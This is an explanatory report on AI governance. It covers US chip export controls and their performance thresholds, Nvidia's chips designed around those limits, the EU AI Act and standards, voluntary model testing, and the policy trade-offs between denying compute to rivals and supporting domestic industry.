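# How governments steer AI development through chip supply, technical standards and security rules

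## What governments can act on, and who does it

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability of its time. Making one takes thousands of specialised chips, a data centre to hold them, months of computation and a company rich enough to pay for it all. Governments can limit who buys the chips, set or adopt technical standards for testing and managing models, and require developers to protect finished models against theft and misuse. The United States has relied on export controls on chips, which it has revised every year since 2022. The European Union has used a general law, the AI Act, which leaves much of its detail to technical standards.

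US documents from late 2026 refer to AI as "super intelligence", or SI. *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself* (Dinner, 2026) reported on an executive order that makes this change in agency communications. The new term does not indicate a level of capability, and a rule on "SI chips" covers the same processors that earlier rules called AI chips.

### From chip design to user

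An AI chip, such as Nvidia's H100, is a processor built for AI calculations. Engineers lay out its circuits with specialised design software and send the files to a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs. Machines there repeat three steps many times: printing the circuit pattern onto silicon with light, depositing thin layers of material and etching material away. In the last step, called packaging, a factory joins the processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supply data fast enough to keep it running.

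Data centre operators then wire thousands of these chips together to provide compute, the computing power used to train or run models. The amount of compute is in effect the number of chips multiplied by their speed and the hours they run. A developer can own the data centre or rent time in someone else's. Renting makes regulation harder, because a Chinese company can use chips in Malaysia without any entering China.

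During a training run the chips work through enormous amounts of text and other data and adjust billions of numbers until the model predicts well. Regulators measure the size of a run in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on two numbers, such as one multiplication. A common legal threshold is 10^26 of them. An H100 is rated at roughly 10^15 sixteen-bit operations per second, and if a run achieves 40% of that, 25,000 H100s need

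10^26 ÷ (25,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 10^7 seconds,

or about four months.

Training produces numbers called model weights. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, from 2024, has 405 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up about 810 gigabytes, which fits on one ordinary disk. Someone could therefore carry the weights out in a pocket, even though the inputs to training fill a building. Anyone who copies the file can run the model without paying for the training.

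Most users reach the model through an app or a programming interface and never hold its weights, so the developer can refuse a request or close an account. Some developers publish the weights instead, and nobody can take them back after that. The Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 in June 2026, according to *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*, a page from the US standards institute NIST.

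| Stage | Tool that acts there | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Licences for design software | US requirement for sales to China, imposed and lifted in 2025 |
| Manufacture | Controls on chipmaking machines; checks by foundries on their customers | Foundry rule of January 2025 |
| Sale and shipment | Export licences for chips | Nvidia's H200, reviewed case by case for China since January 2026 |
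| Data centre | Limits on renting to certain customers; functions in the chip that report on or restrict its use | Remote-access rule of November 2026 |
| Training run | Duties that start at a compute threshold; standards for testing and risk management | EU AI Act, from 10^25 FLOP |
| Weights | Security requirements; export controls on the file | US control on weights of January 2025, since rescinded |
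| Access for users | Testing before release; limits on who may use the model | US voluntary review of June 2026 |

An export control is a legal restriction on sending goods, software or technology abroad, such as the US limits on AI chips for China. It usually requires the seller to get a government licence before shipping. In 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip in China, and later approved sales. A technical standard is an agreed document on how to build, test or manage something. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets out how an organisation should manage its AI systems, and a company may ignore it unless a law or a customer requires it.

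### Why chips became the first target

Data and algorithms are easy to copy, but chips are physical objects that someone has to make and ship, and very few companies can make the best ones.

Nvidia, an American firm, designs most of the AI chips on the market. Analysts in 2025 generally estimated its share of sales at 80% or more, depending on whether they counted the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. AMD is its main American rival. Both companies depend on design software from a few suppliers, chiefly Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, and both have their most advanced chips made by TSMC in Taiwan. The research firm TrendForce put TSMC's share of the world's foundry revenue at about 70% in the second quarter of 2025; Samsung, in second place, had about 7%. The three main producers of high-bandwidth memory are SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung, which Counterpoint Research estimated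 had 62%, 21% and 17% of shipments in the same quarter. Their ranking can change within a year.

The supply chain is narrowest at chipmaking equipment. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only company that sells extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan supply much of the other equipment. A government that can influence these firms can slow a rival's chip industry as well as its chip purchases. McGuire (2025), in *Export Control Loopholes*, told a House subcommittee that controls on chips and chipmaking equipment are among the most powerful tools Washington has in its technological competition with China. He is well informed but hardly neutral, since he helped develop such policies at the White House and the State Department.

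Most of these factories are outside the United States, but the foreign direct product rule can put an item made abroad under US controls if its maker used certain US technology, software or equipment. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) describes how the government widened the rule in 2020 to cover chips that any firm made for the Chinese company Huawei, and again in 2024 to cover more chips and chipmaking machines. Washington also negotiated with the Dutch and Japanese governments to align their controls with its own. Gaps remained, and *Congress Targets Advanced Chip-Making Equipment To Stifle Chinese Progress in AI Race* (2026), from the Washington think tank FDD, describes an April 2026 bill that would tighten the equipment controls and press both allies to match them.

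Concentrated supply gives other governments leverage too. China dominates the supply of several materials that chipmakers and other manufacturers need, and it has answered US controls with its own export controls on gallium, germanium and rare earth magnets. The Congressional Research Service reports that in July 2025 BIS, the US export control agency, dropped its new licence requirement for chip design software after China agreed to resume licensing rare earth magnets for US firms. Governments planning a control at one chokepoint should therefore consider which chokepoints the other side holds. Critics also argue that, over time, the controls push China to build its own industry. China set that goal in 2014, years before the controls, so the dispute is about how much they speed it up.

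### Who may compel, and who may only recommend

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, has the strongest powers, under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Act lets the Commerce Secretary list controlled items and foreign persons of concern, require licences and attach conditions to them, revoke licences, demand information, and inspect or seize goods. The Secretary can also notify a single company that it needs a licence, which is much faster than writing a general rule. The department may also require, where feasible, "identification of items subject to controls", which could be relevant to chip-tracking measures.

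Under the U.S. Code, breaking these rules carries a criminal fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. The statutory civil maximum is $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. For AI chips, the transaction value sets the limit, so an illegal shipment worth $100 million could bring the seller a civil fine of up to $200 million.

The government has been testing two of the Act's limits. The Act covers exports, re-exports and transfers of items, plus certain activities of US persons, and BIS long advised that its regulations did not cover selling computing capacity as a service. In November 2026, BIS issued a rule on remote access, the use of chips in someone else's data centre. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had earlier backed a bill to add this power, apparently because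 it thought the bill was necessary. BIS (2026) credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing and directing the rule, and WilmerHale takes that wording as a sign of disagreement inside the government.

The other limit is that the Act forbids any fee in connection with a licence application. In January 2026 the government nonetheless opened a path for sales of Nvidia's H200 to China and put a 25% import tariff on the same class of chip, which has to pass through the United States for testing on its way there. In *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026), the Congressional Research Service considers it debatable whether the statutes permit this, and uncertain whether it is compatible with the Constitution's ban on export taxes. The Service also doubts that a court will decide, because chip sellers have the clearest standing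 to sue, but if they won, the government could refuse the licences. The reach of BIS's authority therefore depends partly on whether anyone has a reason to challenge it.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also in the Commerce Department, has no comparable powers over AI developers. NIST's *Advancing AI* describes it as the federal coordinator for AI standards, which are all voluntary. It prepares early "zero drafts" and submits them to the standards process run by the private sector, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members*. Its testing centre, CAISSI, began as the US AI Safety Institute and was renamed CAISI in 2025, which FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* interprets as a turn away from "safety". It took its present name in 2026. CAISSI evaluates models under voluntary agreements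 with developers. Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, reported new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, and more than 40 completed evaluations, some of them of unreleased models. CAISSI also publishes guidance that developers are not legally required to follow. In November 2026 it asked for comments on a draft about measuring uplift, the extra ability an AI system gives its user, as NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced.

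The White House has kept to the same voluntary approach, with one exception. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 asks developers to give the government 30 days to examine certain new models before other trusted partners receive them. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order does not require licensing and leaves a gap if a major developer declines. The exception, which the same report mentions, is that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. The US government may therefore go beyond an agency's formal remit when a model alarms it.

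In the European Union, the European Commission enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models through its AI Office. It can demand documents from developers, evaluate their models itself, and require a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. National governments, rather than the Commission, license exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, so the Dutch government decides whether ASML can export its machines.

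The European standards bodies, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, are private associations and cannot compel anyone. They draft standards at the Commission's request. Once the Commission publishes a reference to a standard in the EU's Official Journal, it becomes a harmonised standard, and a company that follows it is legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers. A company may comply in another way, but then has to prove that it meets those requirements.

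US states can regulate developers that do business there. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Large developers must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. States cannot regulate chip exports, because the Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce with foreign nations.

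### Main decisions, October 2022 to November 2026

- 7 October 2022: BIS restricts exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, citing military modernisation and surveillance, as BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) recalls.
- October 2023: BIS extends the limits to the A800 and H800, which Nvidia had adapted for China to stay within the 2022 rule.
- 1 August 2024: The EU AI Act enters into force.
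- December 2024: BIS adds high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment, and restricts sales to 140 more Chinese entities.
- 15 January 2025: BIS publishes the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips that also covers closed model weights from 10^26 operations, as Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025) explains.
- 16 January 2025: BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) sets out checks for foundries and packaging firms.
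- May 2025: BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.
- August 2025: BIS approves sales of Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308 to China, with 15% of the proceeds to go to the US government.
- 29 September 2025: California's governor signs SB 53.
- 14–15 January 2026: The president imposes the 25% chip tariff, and BIS begins case-by-case review of H200 sales to China.
- 2 June 2026: Executive Order 14409 creates the voluntary review of frontier models.
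- 19 November 2026: The remote-access rule takes effect and rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

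## Choosing a policy tool for a given goal

Governments try to steer AI for several reasons, and a measure that serves one of them may do nothing for another. Six goals come up most often:

- Deny capability to a rival state, the aim of the chip rules that BIS wrote for China.
- Slow development everywhere, including at home. No major government has adopted this goal, though some researchers want governments to keep the option open.
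- See who trains what. A US executive order of October 2023 made companies report large training runs and large clusters of chips, until the next president revoked it in January 2025.
- Set a minimum of safety. The EU AI Act and California's SB 53 place duties on developers of the largest models.
- Prevent the theft of model weights.
- Keep industry at home, meaning factories, jobs and export sales.

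The two goals that conflict most often are denying chips to rivals and supporting domestic industry. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that the US would refuse to license H200 sales to China. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the agency, said that controlled sales would strengthen the American technology ecosystem, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had argued that shutting US chipmakers out of China could help their Chinese competitors. The conditions printed in the Federal Register reflect both goals. Exports may not delay orders from US customers, shipments to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of US sales of the same product, and Chinese buyers must screen out unauthorised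 remote users. Selling chips to spread US technology also requires the other government to allow imports, and Beijing restricted them to protect its own industry. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong when Nvidia stopped shipping in November 2026.

On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department both promoted and restricted exports. It named 33 industry groups that will sell complete packages of US chips, models and applications abroad, according to *美国推动全栈 AI / SI 技术出海*, a report from the Chinese technology site IT之家. It also released the remote-access rule, which requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The rescinded AI Diffusion Rule had tried to combine both aims in one system. Wiley Rein summarised its goal as keeping advanced models from malicious actors while supplying trusted countries.

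Other pairs of goals conflict less visibly. A regulator that collects details of every large training run becomes a target for spies, so better oversight can make theft easier. Chip controls encourage smuggling, and smuggled chips disappear from the records that a later agreement to slow development would need. Whoever drafts a rule should therefore state which goal takes priority, or licensing officers will decide case by case.

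### The case for acting through compute

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known argument for using compute to pursue many of these goals. Several of its authors worked at OpenAI at the time. The paper compares compute with data, algorithms and skilled people, and rates only compute highly on all four properties that make an input easy to govern: it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and few companies produce it. Developments since then have weakened each property to a different degree.

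Large computing clusters are hard to hide. By one estimate, 20,000 H100s draw more than 25 megawatts before cooling, and they need a big building and a power connection. Finding the building does not reveal what runs inside, however. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that software can recognise AI training from power and network use with 95% accuracy, but researchers have not systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work. Developers can also spread a training run over many small sites. Ansari cites start-ups that trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections, though the method would have to scale up about fortyfold to match the size of Llama 3.1 405B. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) adds that a regulator who finds one site may be unable to prove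 that it is part of a larger run. Most AI computing power is still in relatively few large data centres.

Whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, which nobody can do with a published algorithm. Renting separates the holder from the user, but governments can still restrict access if the law reaches the data centre operator. As US rules tightened, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips, and Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips could apparently rent them there, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Data centre operators could always have cut those customers off, but they had no clear legal duty to do so until the remote-access rule created one for large customers.

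Quantifiability has suffered more. Officials can measure compute, but they care about what a model can do, and the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates that it falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If r is that factor, the time until the same ability needs a tenth of the compute is

log 10 ÷ log r years,

which gives about two years for r = 3 and seven months for r = 60. A rule-writer thus has little idea how long a threshold will last. Some dangerous abilities may never need much compute: AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took less than 10^23 operations. Restricting compute may do little to slow the underlying research either. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) suggests that only very tight caps would slow it dramatically.

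Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that old abilities get cheaper, but reply that the newest models keep needing more compute, so few companies can build them and a regulator can still find those companies. This argument supports rules for leading developers, but it gives little support to a plan to keep one particular ability from a rival, who can wait for that ability to get cheaper.

The supply chain remains narrow, though China is expanding its own. Global Times' *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (2026) reports that the Chinese foundry SMIC raised its monthly capacity by about a tenth in a year. The newspaper belongs to the Chinese state, and the figure does not separate advanced chips from simple ones. The article's quote from a Chinese analyst, who calls the most advanced lithography machines a remaining bottleneck, is more informative. Built-in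 functions that meter or restrict a chip's use need an estimated 18 months to four years of development, then four more years to spread widely. Ansari worries that by then the US and its allies may no longer be able to insist on them.

### Goals and tools compared

| Goal | Tool and how it acts | Who must comply | What officials can observe | How it typically fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deny capability to a rival | Export licences for chips and chipmaking machines limit the rival's compute | Chip sellers, resellers, foreign data centres | Shipments, licence applications, customs data | Smuggling, renting, the rival's own chips |
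| Slow development overall | A cap on training compute, with chips gathered in monitored data centres | Developers, data centres, every state with many chips | Chip stocks, large clusters, power use | A major state stays out; cheaper training makes the cap too high |
| See who trains what | Reporting duties and checks on cloud customers | Developers, cloud providers | Chip-hours, cluster size, customer identity | Customers split work between providers; developers misreport |
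| Set a minimum of safety | Duties to test models and manage risk, with details in standards | Developers above a threshold | Test results, published plans, incident reports | Paper compliance; dangerous models below the threshold |
| Prevent theft | Security requirements for weights | Developers, data centres that hold weights | Audits, trial attacks, reported breaches | Insiders; attackers stronger than the rule assumed |
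| Keep industry at home | Subsidies, tariffs, priority for domestic buyers, export promotion | Recipients of aid; importers and exporters | Plants, sales, jobs | Paying for what firms would do anyway; retaliation |

Slowing AI development overall demands the most from governments. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt. He says states would have to ban training above a threshold, move all but small chip clusters into monitored data centres, track every new chip and restrict research that makes training cheaper. They would also have to let rivals verify all this, because a state that slows down alone risks falling behind.

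His plan concentrates on training because a finished model is much harder to contain. A frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train, but only a few to run. Controls on compute are therefore most effective before the model has been trained.

### Tools that enlarge supply

Governments can increase the supply of computing power as well as restrict it. The US CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion in manufacturing incentives, and the Commerce Department awarded TSMC up to $6.6 billion of that for plants in Arizona. Such subsidies reduce dependence on Taiwan, but plants take years to build, and increasing the chip supply works against any attempt to slow AI down.

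Public computing facilities are smaller and more selective. A US pilot programme, the National AI Research Resource, has given academics computing time since 2024, and the EU's "AI factories" give researchers and start-ups access to supercomputers. Governments choose the projects, so they can favour safety research or make testing a condition of access.

Export promotion aims to get other countries using American technology before they adopt Chinese alternatives. The Commerce Department launched the American AI Exports Program in October 2025 (Smith, 2026, *National AI Center to Connect AI Firms With Federal Buyers*). The program received 78 applications in its first round, roughly three times what officials had expected (IANS, *US steps up AI, minerals race against China*). Approved groups get priority in export licensing and help with federal finance. In August 2026, the State Department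 followed with a program to speed trade in AI goods with allies (PYMNTS, 2026, *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies*). High demand does not prove that the exports program changes anything, and Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warn against using it to approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. A fair test would count the sales American firms would otherwise have lost.

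### An example: a model with dangerous cyber abilities

Suppose a developer will soon finish a model that can find and exploit unknown software flaws, and its government wants to keep that ability from a hostile state. The hostile state could train a similar model, steal the weights or open an account under a false name. Each policy tool mainly blocks one of these routes.

A chip control makes training harder for the target state, but that state keeps the chips it already has and any it can smuggle in. Some Chinese developers may have trained on banned Nvidia Blackwell chips, according to a study described in Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China*. At best, the government imposing the control gains time. On Barnett's range, a state with a tenth of the leader's compute could match the leader's ability in seven months to two years if it kept up with advances in algorithms.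 BIS can change the rules quickly. It put the remote-access rule into force within days and gave existing providers 90 days to get a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). The effect on a rival's total compute is slower because chips last for years.

The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rule might cut Nvidia's data centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Nvidia expected to lose no revenue, because other buyers were waiting. China promised countermeasures but didn't name them.

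A security rule addresses the theft of AI models. For a state with capable spies and few chips, theft is the best route because it provides a finished model at once, and running the model needs little hardware. The rule would require the developer to restrict access to the weights, watch for copying and protect the data centre. Stopping a leading intelligence service requires the top two of RAND's five security levels. Reaching them could take years, so the rule must be in place well before the model is built. The developer bears the expense, and its research may slow down. But no company gives up a foreign market, so the total cost is probably far below that of a chip control.

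A limit on access works fastest. When the Commerce Department restricted foreign access to two Anthropic models in June 2026, the company switched them off for everyone because it could not quickly separate foreign users, as Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports. Such a fast cutoff also hurts legitimate customers, including those who would use the model to repair their own software. The limit doesn't stop someone who steals the model, and it is too late once the developer has published the weights.

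For this goal, the government should work on security first. It can then limit access at release while defenders fix the flaws that the model can find. Chip controls are worthwhile mainly against a state that could otherwise train such a model soon, and only if the government imposes them early.

### Objections and replies

Chip controls are a blunt tool because governments cannot reliably see what buyers do with the chips, so the controls affect a hospital and a weapons laboratory alike. Sastry and colleagues accept this, and would reserve compute controls for harms too large for anyone to compensate afterwards. They add that data centre AI chips made up less than 1% of advanced chips in 2022, so controls can leave consumers alone, though this would do little for a hospital that needs data centre chips.

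Officials who decide who gets compute could also favour large companies or punish critics. The same authors propose public comment on draft rules, judicial review and independent inspectors. US export control law falls short of this standard because the Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS from the usual duty to consult before making a rule and from most judicial review. BIS invited comments on the remote-access rule only when the rule took effect.

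Other governments object on grounds of sovereignty. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) points out that, under the remote-access rule, a foreign data centre may need US permission to change how it uses chips it already owns. The defence that buyers of US chips accept US conditions is weaker here, because BIS now claims that its ban on such remote-access rentals dates from 2023, which surprised many of the companies concerned. Ansari expects even more resistance to chips that a foreign government could switch off. Some researchers would require several governments to agree before a chip is switched off, but nobody has designed such a system in detail.

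Compute thresholds have had little effect on open research so far. In 2024, Sastry and colleagues estimated that renting enough compute for a training run of 10^26 operations would cost $100 million or more, far more than any university laboratory can afford. As training gets cheaper, a government that wants to cover models with the same abilities must lower its threshold, which will then apply to more academics. Barnett argues that holding back AI for more than a few months would probably require limits on research itself. Such limits would harm open science far more than a compute threshold, and free time on a public supercomputer would not make up for the harm.

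## Setting the performance limits in a chip export rule

To control chip exports, a government must specify in numbers which chips need a licence. Officials choose a measure of performance, a cut-off, a list of destinations and a policy for deciding on applications. Chip makers then work out what they can still sell. Nvidia has designed several products to fall just below an American limit, and officials have then moved the limit.

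### Measuring a chip's performance

US rules measure a chip by its total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the rule uses the highest result. Most chips perform about twice as many operations per second when each operation uses half as many bits, so the choice of bit length usually makes little difference. BIS counts a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations because chip makers count them that way in their datasheets.

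Nvidia's datasheet for the H100 gives 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second. That figure assumes that the chip can skip half of its calculations because they involve zeros. The ordinary rate is about 990 trillion, so

TPP = 990 × 16 ≈ 15,800.

Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres, counting only silicon with modern transistor designs. The H100 measures 814 square millimetres:

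performance density = 15,800 ÷ 814 ≈ 19.4.

Without a density limit, a company could split one powerful chip into several weaker ones, keep each below the TPP limit and let the buyer wire them together. To get below a density limit, a designer has to spread the same performance over more silicon, which makes each unit of computing more expensive.

TPP leaves out memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip reads data from its memory, which often determines how fast a finished model can generate text. To produce each token (a word or piece of a word) for a single user, the chip has to read nearly all of the model's weights. For a model with 70 billion weights stored at one byte each, an H100, which reads 3,350 gigabytes per second, can produce at most 3,350 ÷ 70 ≈ 48 tokens per second. The H20, which Nvidia designed for China, reads 4,000 gigabytes per second and can produce up to 57, although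 its TPP is less than a sixth of the H100's. Calculation speed matters more when a chip serves many users at once, and more still in training. A limit on TPP alone therefore restricts training more than it restricts the use of finished models.

A limit on each chip's performance does not cap the total computing power a buyer can acquire. Seven H20s together have slightly more total processing performance (TPP) than one H100, so a buyer willing to pay for the extra electricity and wiring can make up much of the lost performance by using more chips.

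Companies that must obey a rule also need limits based on numbers they can observe. A foundry sees the layout of a customer's chip but may not know how fast it will run. In 2023 BIS therefore told foundries to treat a chip with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory as a warning sign in orders linked to certain countries.

### The limits and the chips designed around them

The figures below come from Nvidia's published or reported specifications, and the densities follow from them.

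| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Connection to other chips (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,990 | 6.0 | 600 | 2,000 |
| A800, for China | 4,990 | 6.0 | 400 | 2,000 |
| H100 | 15,800 | 19.4 | 900 | 3,350 |
| H800, for China | 15,800 | 19.4 | 400 | 3,350 |
| H20, for China | 2,370 | 2.9 | 900 | 4,000 |
| H200 | 15,800 | 19.4 | 900 | 4,800 |

The October 2022 rule required a licence for chips with both a total processing performance (TPP, as it is now called) of at least 4,800 and a connection to other chips of at least 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia avoided the requirement by cutting the connection speed to 400 gigabytes per second in the A800 and H800, leaving the TPP unchanged. Slower connections slow training when thousands of chips work on one model, because the chips constantly exchange results, but engineers can arrange the work so that they exchange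 less. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection speed and added density. The new rule had two tiers:

- A full licence requirement for chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, or a TPP of 1,600 or more and a density of at least 5.92.
- A lighter requirement for data centre chips with a TPP between 2,400 and 4,800 and a density between 1.6 and 5.92, or a TPP of 1,600 or more and a density between 3.2 and 5.92. An exporter could notify BIS and wait 25 days for an answer instead of applying for a licence.

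Nvidia designed the H20 to stay below the lower tier's thresholds. Its TPP of 2,370 is just under 2,400, and its density of 2.9 is just under 3.2. The chip uses the same large piece of silicon as the H100, with much of it switched off. The rule had no limit on memory bandwidth and no longer limited connection speed, so Nvidia could give the H20 more memory bandwidth than the H100 and the same connection speed. Nvidia also reduced the performance of a gaming card, the RTX 4090, to bring its TPP under 4,800.

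In December 2024, BIS began requiring licences for high-bandwidth memory that delivers more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, which covered all such memory then in production. No chip maker designed a product to stay under this limit. Reuters had reported in August 2024 that Chinese companies were stockpiling Samsung's memory because they expected the controls. The rule exempted memory already joined to a processor, so it hindered Chinese companies designing their own AI chips but did not stop exports of the H20.

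In April 2025 the government used its power to notify individual companies to tell Nvidia that it needed a licence for the H20. Nvidia told investors that the requirement covered chips with the H20's memory bandwidth, connection speed or a combination of the two, and that it expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on stock and purchase commitments. By July the government had changed its mind. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, told CNBC that the H20 was only Nvidia's fourth-best chip and that sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. He also linked the decision to the trade deal over rare earth magnets. The government issued licences in August.

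Regulators could close such gaps by limiting calculation speed, memory bandwidth and connection speed separately. This would leave designers less room to work around the rule, but it would also cover more products that pose little risk and make the rule harder to follow. Companies told BIS that only a small group of specialists could fully understand the 2022 rule, and that smaller firms would refuse lawful sales to be safe. BIS disagreed but simplified the calculation. BIS can close a gap faster by sending letters to individual companies than by issuing a new rule, but companies can't plan for those letters.

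### Destinations and licence decisions

The 2022 rule applied to China and Macau. A year later BIS extended it to several dozen other countries, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam. BIS applies a presumption of denial to licence applications if the destination is Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. For the other countries it applies a presumption of approval, unless the buyer has its headquarters or ultimate parent company in Macau or an embargoed country.

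The headquarters test applies worldwide, so a Chinese company needs a licence even to put H100s in its own data centre in Germany. BIS explained that Chinese companies could otherwise train their models on servers they had set up abroad. The remote-access rule of November 2026 deals with servers that these companies rent.

Under a presumption of denial, officials reject an application unless the exporter gives them a reason to make an exception. In case-by-case review, they weigh each application without a presumption either way. Companies are more likely to apply when they have a real chance of approval, so when the Bureau of Industry and Security moved the H200 to case-by-case review, it expected about 100 more applications a year.

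Case-by-case review also makes the effect of a rule hard to predict from its text. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that by 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, but none had shipped. Both companies are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, which is separate from the export rules and doesn't by itself block a licence.

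### The January 2026 rule on H200-class chips

President Trump announced in December 2025 that he would allow sales of the H200 and AMD's MI325X to China in exchange for a 25% fee, as JD Supra recounts. BIS published the rule five weeks later.

A chip qualifies for case-by-case review if its TPP is below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 is well within both limits. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of about 6,000 gigabytes per second. It is only just under the TPP limit, so officials apparently chose that limit to fit it. Nvidia's newer B200, with a TPP of about 36,000, still does not qualify. The H200 has nearly seven times the TPP of the H20, which the same administration had blocked nine months earlier.

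BIS measures the 50% volume cap in TPP and counts every sale since the product's launch. If American customers had bought a million H200s, Chinese customers could buy 500,000. A version made only for China would have no American sales and therefore a quota of zero, so Nvidia can't sell another China-only chip like the A800 or the H20. The cap's weakness is that old sales always count, so Nvidia can still fill its Chinese quota with H200s after its American customers have moved on to better chips.

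The exporter must show that American orders will not be delayed and certify that the sale will not take up foundry capacity that would otherwise serve American customers. Members of both parties had wanted a broader duty to serve US buyers first, but Congress dropped it from the previous year's defence bill after Nvidia opposed it, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). It is much harder to check whether a factory would otherwise have made chips for Americans than whether orders were delayed, because delayed orders leave a record.

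Before export, an independent laboratory in the United States must test at least a sample of chips from each batch in every shipment. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the country and no financial interest in the sale. The test confirms that the chips match the licence application, but it can't show who will use them.

BIS depends on what the exporter learns from its customer. The application must describe how the Chinese buyer screens its own customers and protects the building, and must list remote users from China and seven other places. Military users must not have access. If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must also verify that the buyer will not, without BIS's agreement, give model weights trained on the chips to anyone not named in the licence. Read literally, this could stop a company such as Alibaba from publishing the weights of a model it trained on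 H200s, but the rule does not address publication. American officials can inspect sites in China only with Beijing's cooperation, so they will struggle to confirm much of this.

According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the easier policy applies only to exports from the United States, while shipments from other countries still face a presumption of denial. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so the chip must pass through the United States to qualify, and it incurs the 25% tariff on the way. Chips that stay in the country to build up the American supply chain are exempt from the tariff.

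The government gave economic and security reasons for the change. Trump said the policy would support American jobs and benefit taxpayers, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. BIS said the change would secure the national security benefits of American leadership in AI, and that the conditions would keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. The leadership argument depends on Chinese developers staying with Nvidia instead of moving to Huawei. If Beijing keeps limiting imports, selling H200s adds to China's computing power but does little to hold Huawei back.

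### Congress and the AI OVERWATCH Act

Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, wants Congress to have a say in these sales. His AI OVERWATCH Act would set two performance thresholds in law. Exporters would need a licence to send chips above the lower threshold to countries of concern, and could not send chips above the higher one there. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, said the higher threshold would stop sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which include the B200.

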